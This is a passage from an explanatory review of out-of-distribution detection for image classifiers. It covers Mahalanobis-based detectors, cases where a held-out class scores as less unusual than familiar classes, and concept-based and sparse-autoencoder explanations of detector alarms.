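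Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these differences to how tightly training gathers each class around its mean. Detectors that rely on class means or boundaries did better when the clusters were tight. But tighter clusters don't always help. In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), Ray added a training penalty that pulled each class together, and the average AUROC of a Mahalanobis-based detector fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small and comes from one design, which Ray had also calibrated on pictures from one of the test collections. Garrepalli had seen improvements from a different method of pulling pictures of the same class together.

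Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also partly address the problem of irrelevant directions. They dropped the directions along which the familiar pictures varied least, without using any unfamiliar pictures. This improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, but didn't make it one of the best detectors.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used measurements of the clusters in one convolutional network to predict a useful shortlist of detectors for another. But for ImageNet networks and adapted transformers, the predicted shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same size.

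### When the novel class looks more normal than the normal ones

*Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) shows that a distance-based outlier detector can rank a class left out of training as less unusual than the classes included in it.

Suppose four familiar pictures have distances of 2, 4, 6 and 8 from their neighbours, and two pictures from a hidden class have distances of 1 and 3. A hidden picture scores higher than a familiar one in only one of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.125. Reversing the scores would raise it to 0.875. But if another hidden class has distances of 7 and 9, the original scores already give 0.875, and reversing them would lower it to 0.125. Nobody can tell in advance whether to reverse the scores, because that depends on which kind of novel class turns up.

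Ascárate and colleagues used three image collections and withheld each collection's ten classes in turn. They tested three detectors (distance to nearest neighbours, isolation forest and local outlier factor) on the raw pixels and on a compressed code from a network trained without labels. The table shows how often the AUROC fell below 0.5 and the average share of a picture's nearest neighbours that belonged to a different class.

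| Pictures | Space | AUROC below 0.5 | Neighbours from another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Pixels | 3% | 24% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Compressed code | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 43% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Compressed code | 50% | 79% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 43% | 78% |
| Imagenette | Compressed code | 50% | 84% |

Reversals were much more common when classes mixed heavily. This makes sense because a hidden class in a crowded part of the space has many close neighbours, while an odd photograph of a familiar class may have none. A well-trained classifier's activations usually keep the known classes apart, so these rates don't apply directly to such networks. But a hidden class can still fall in a crowded region, as the dogs that overlapped with cats did.

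The distances may be right in these cases. An ordinary photograph of a hidden class may be less unusual in colour, lighting and composition than a strange photograph of a familiar one. Only a difference in class counts as an anomaly in the test, but the distance depends on every difference the space records, with weights that nobody chose for this purpose.

Users also disagree about which differences matter. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its engineers may want to be alerted that the images have changed, while its doctors may want the network to ignore the scanner and flag only unfamiliar diseases. Li and colleagues warn that training for one goal can harm the other. They trained a network to be uncertain about a varied set of unfamiliar pictures, which helped it detect most new classes, but its accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on altered pictures of the classes it was supposed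 to recognise.

### Explaining an alarm

The Mahalanobis++ results confirm that a detector can be accurate even if nobody can interpret the axes of its space. But an accurate score doesn't show how an input is unusual. A scan from a new machine and a scan of a new disease could both score 9, and a doctor who saw only the number couldn't tell which it was. The nearest-neighbour method helps somewhat because it identifies specific training pictures that a person can compare with the new one, but the person may notice a difference that didn't affect the score.

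Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, tried to explain alarms in terms people can understand. Their method learns a short list of directions, which they call concepts, and scores each patch of a picture along them. A second network rebuilds the layer's activations from these scores alone. The researchers then run the original classifier and detector on the rebuilt activations and check how much of the detector's accuracy survives:

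completeness = (AUROC from concepts − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

If the original AUROC is 0.90 and the rebuilt activations give 0.86, the completeness is (0.86 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5) = 0.9. Training also favours concepts whose scores differ clearly between pictures the detector accepts and those it flags.

In one example, a classifier labels several pictures as dolphins, but the detector flags some of them as unfamiliar. Two of the most important concepts look like dolphin skin and the wavy surface of the sea. A user can compare a flagged picture's scores with the average for familiar dolphins and see, for example, that its skin score is far too low. The user can also learn from the sea concept that the detector may rely on waves, in which case it might flag a dolphin in a swimming pool.

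High completeness doesn't guarantee that people can understand the concepts, because directions that carried the right information in an unreadable form would score just as high. Choi and colleagues also use a separate set of unfamiliar pictures to learn the concepts. If the relevant directions change between kinds of unfamiliar pictures, as Li and colleagues found, an explanation that works for one kind may leave out what matters for another.

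Sparse autoencoders could provide a longer list of directions that doesn't depend on one detector. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a version that keeps the k highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining score is meant to correspond to a single concept, so that a person can see which concepts an unfamiliar input activates.

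Readable directions might improve accuracy as well as explanations. Li and colleagues needed examples of unfamiliar pictures to find the relevant directions, but a person who could read the list might remove directions labelled "bright border" or "watermark" without seeing any such examples. In a fair test, people would choose directions from their labels alone, and the resulting distances would be compared with ordinary Mahalanobis++ on several collections of unfamiliar pictures. Repeating the test with the same number of randomly chosen directions would show whether the labels had helped.

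However, a list of directions learned from pictures without pouches is unlikely to include one for pouches, so any trace of a kangaroo's pouch would fall in the part of the activation vector that the list can't rebuild. The size of that remainder could help trigger an alarm, but a person would still have to look at the picture to find out what triggered it.
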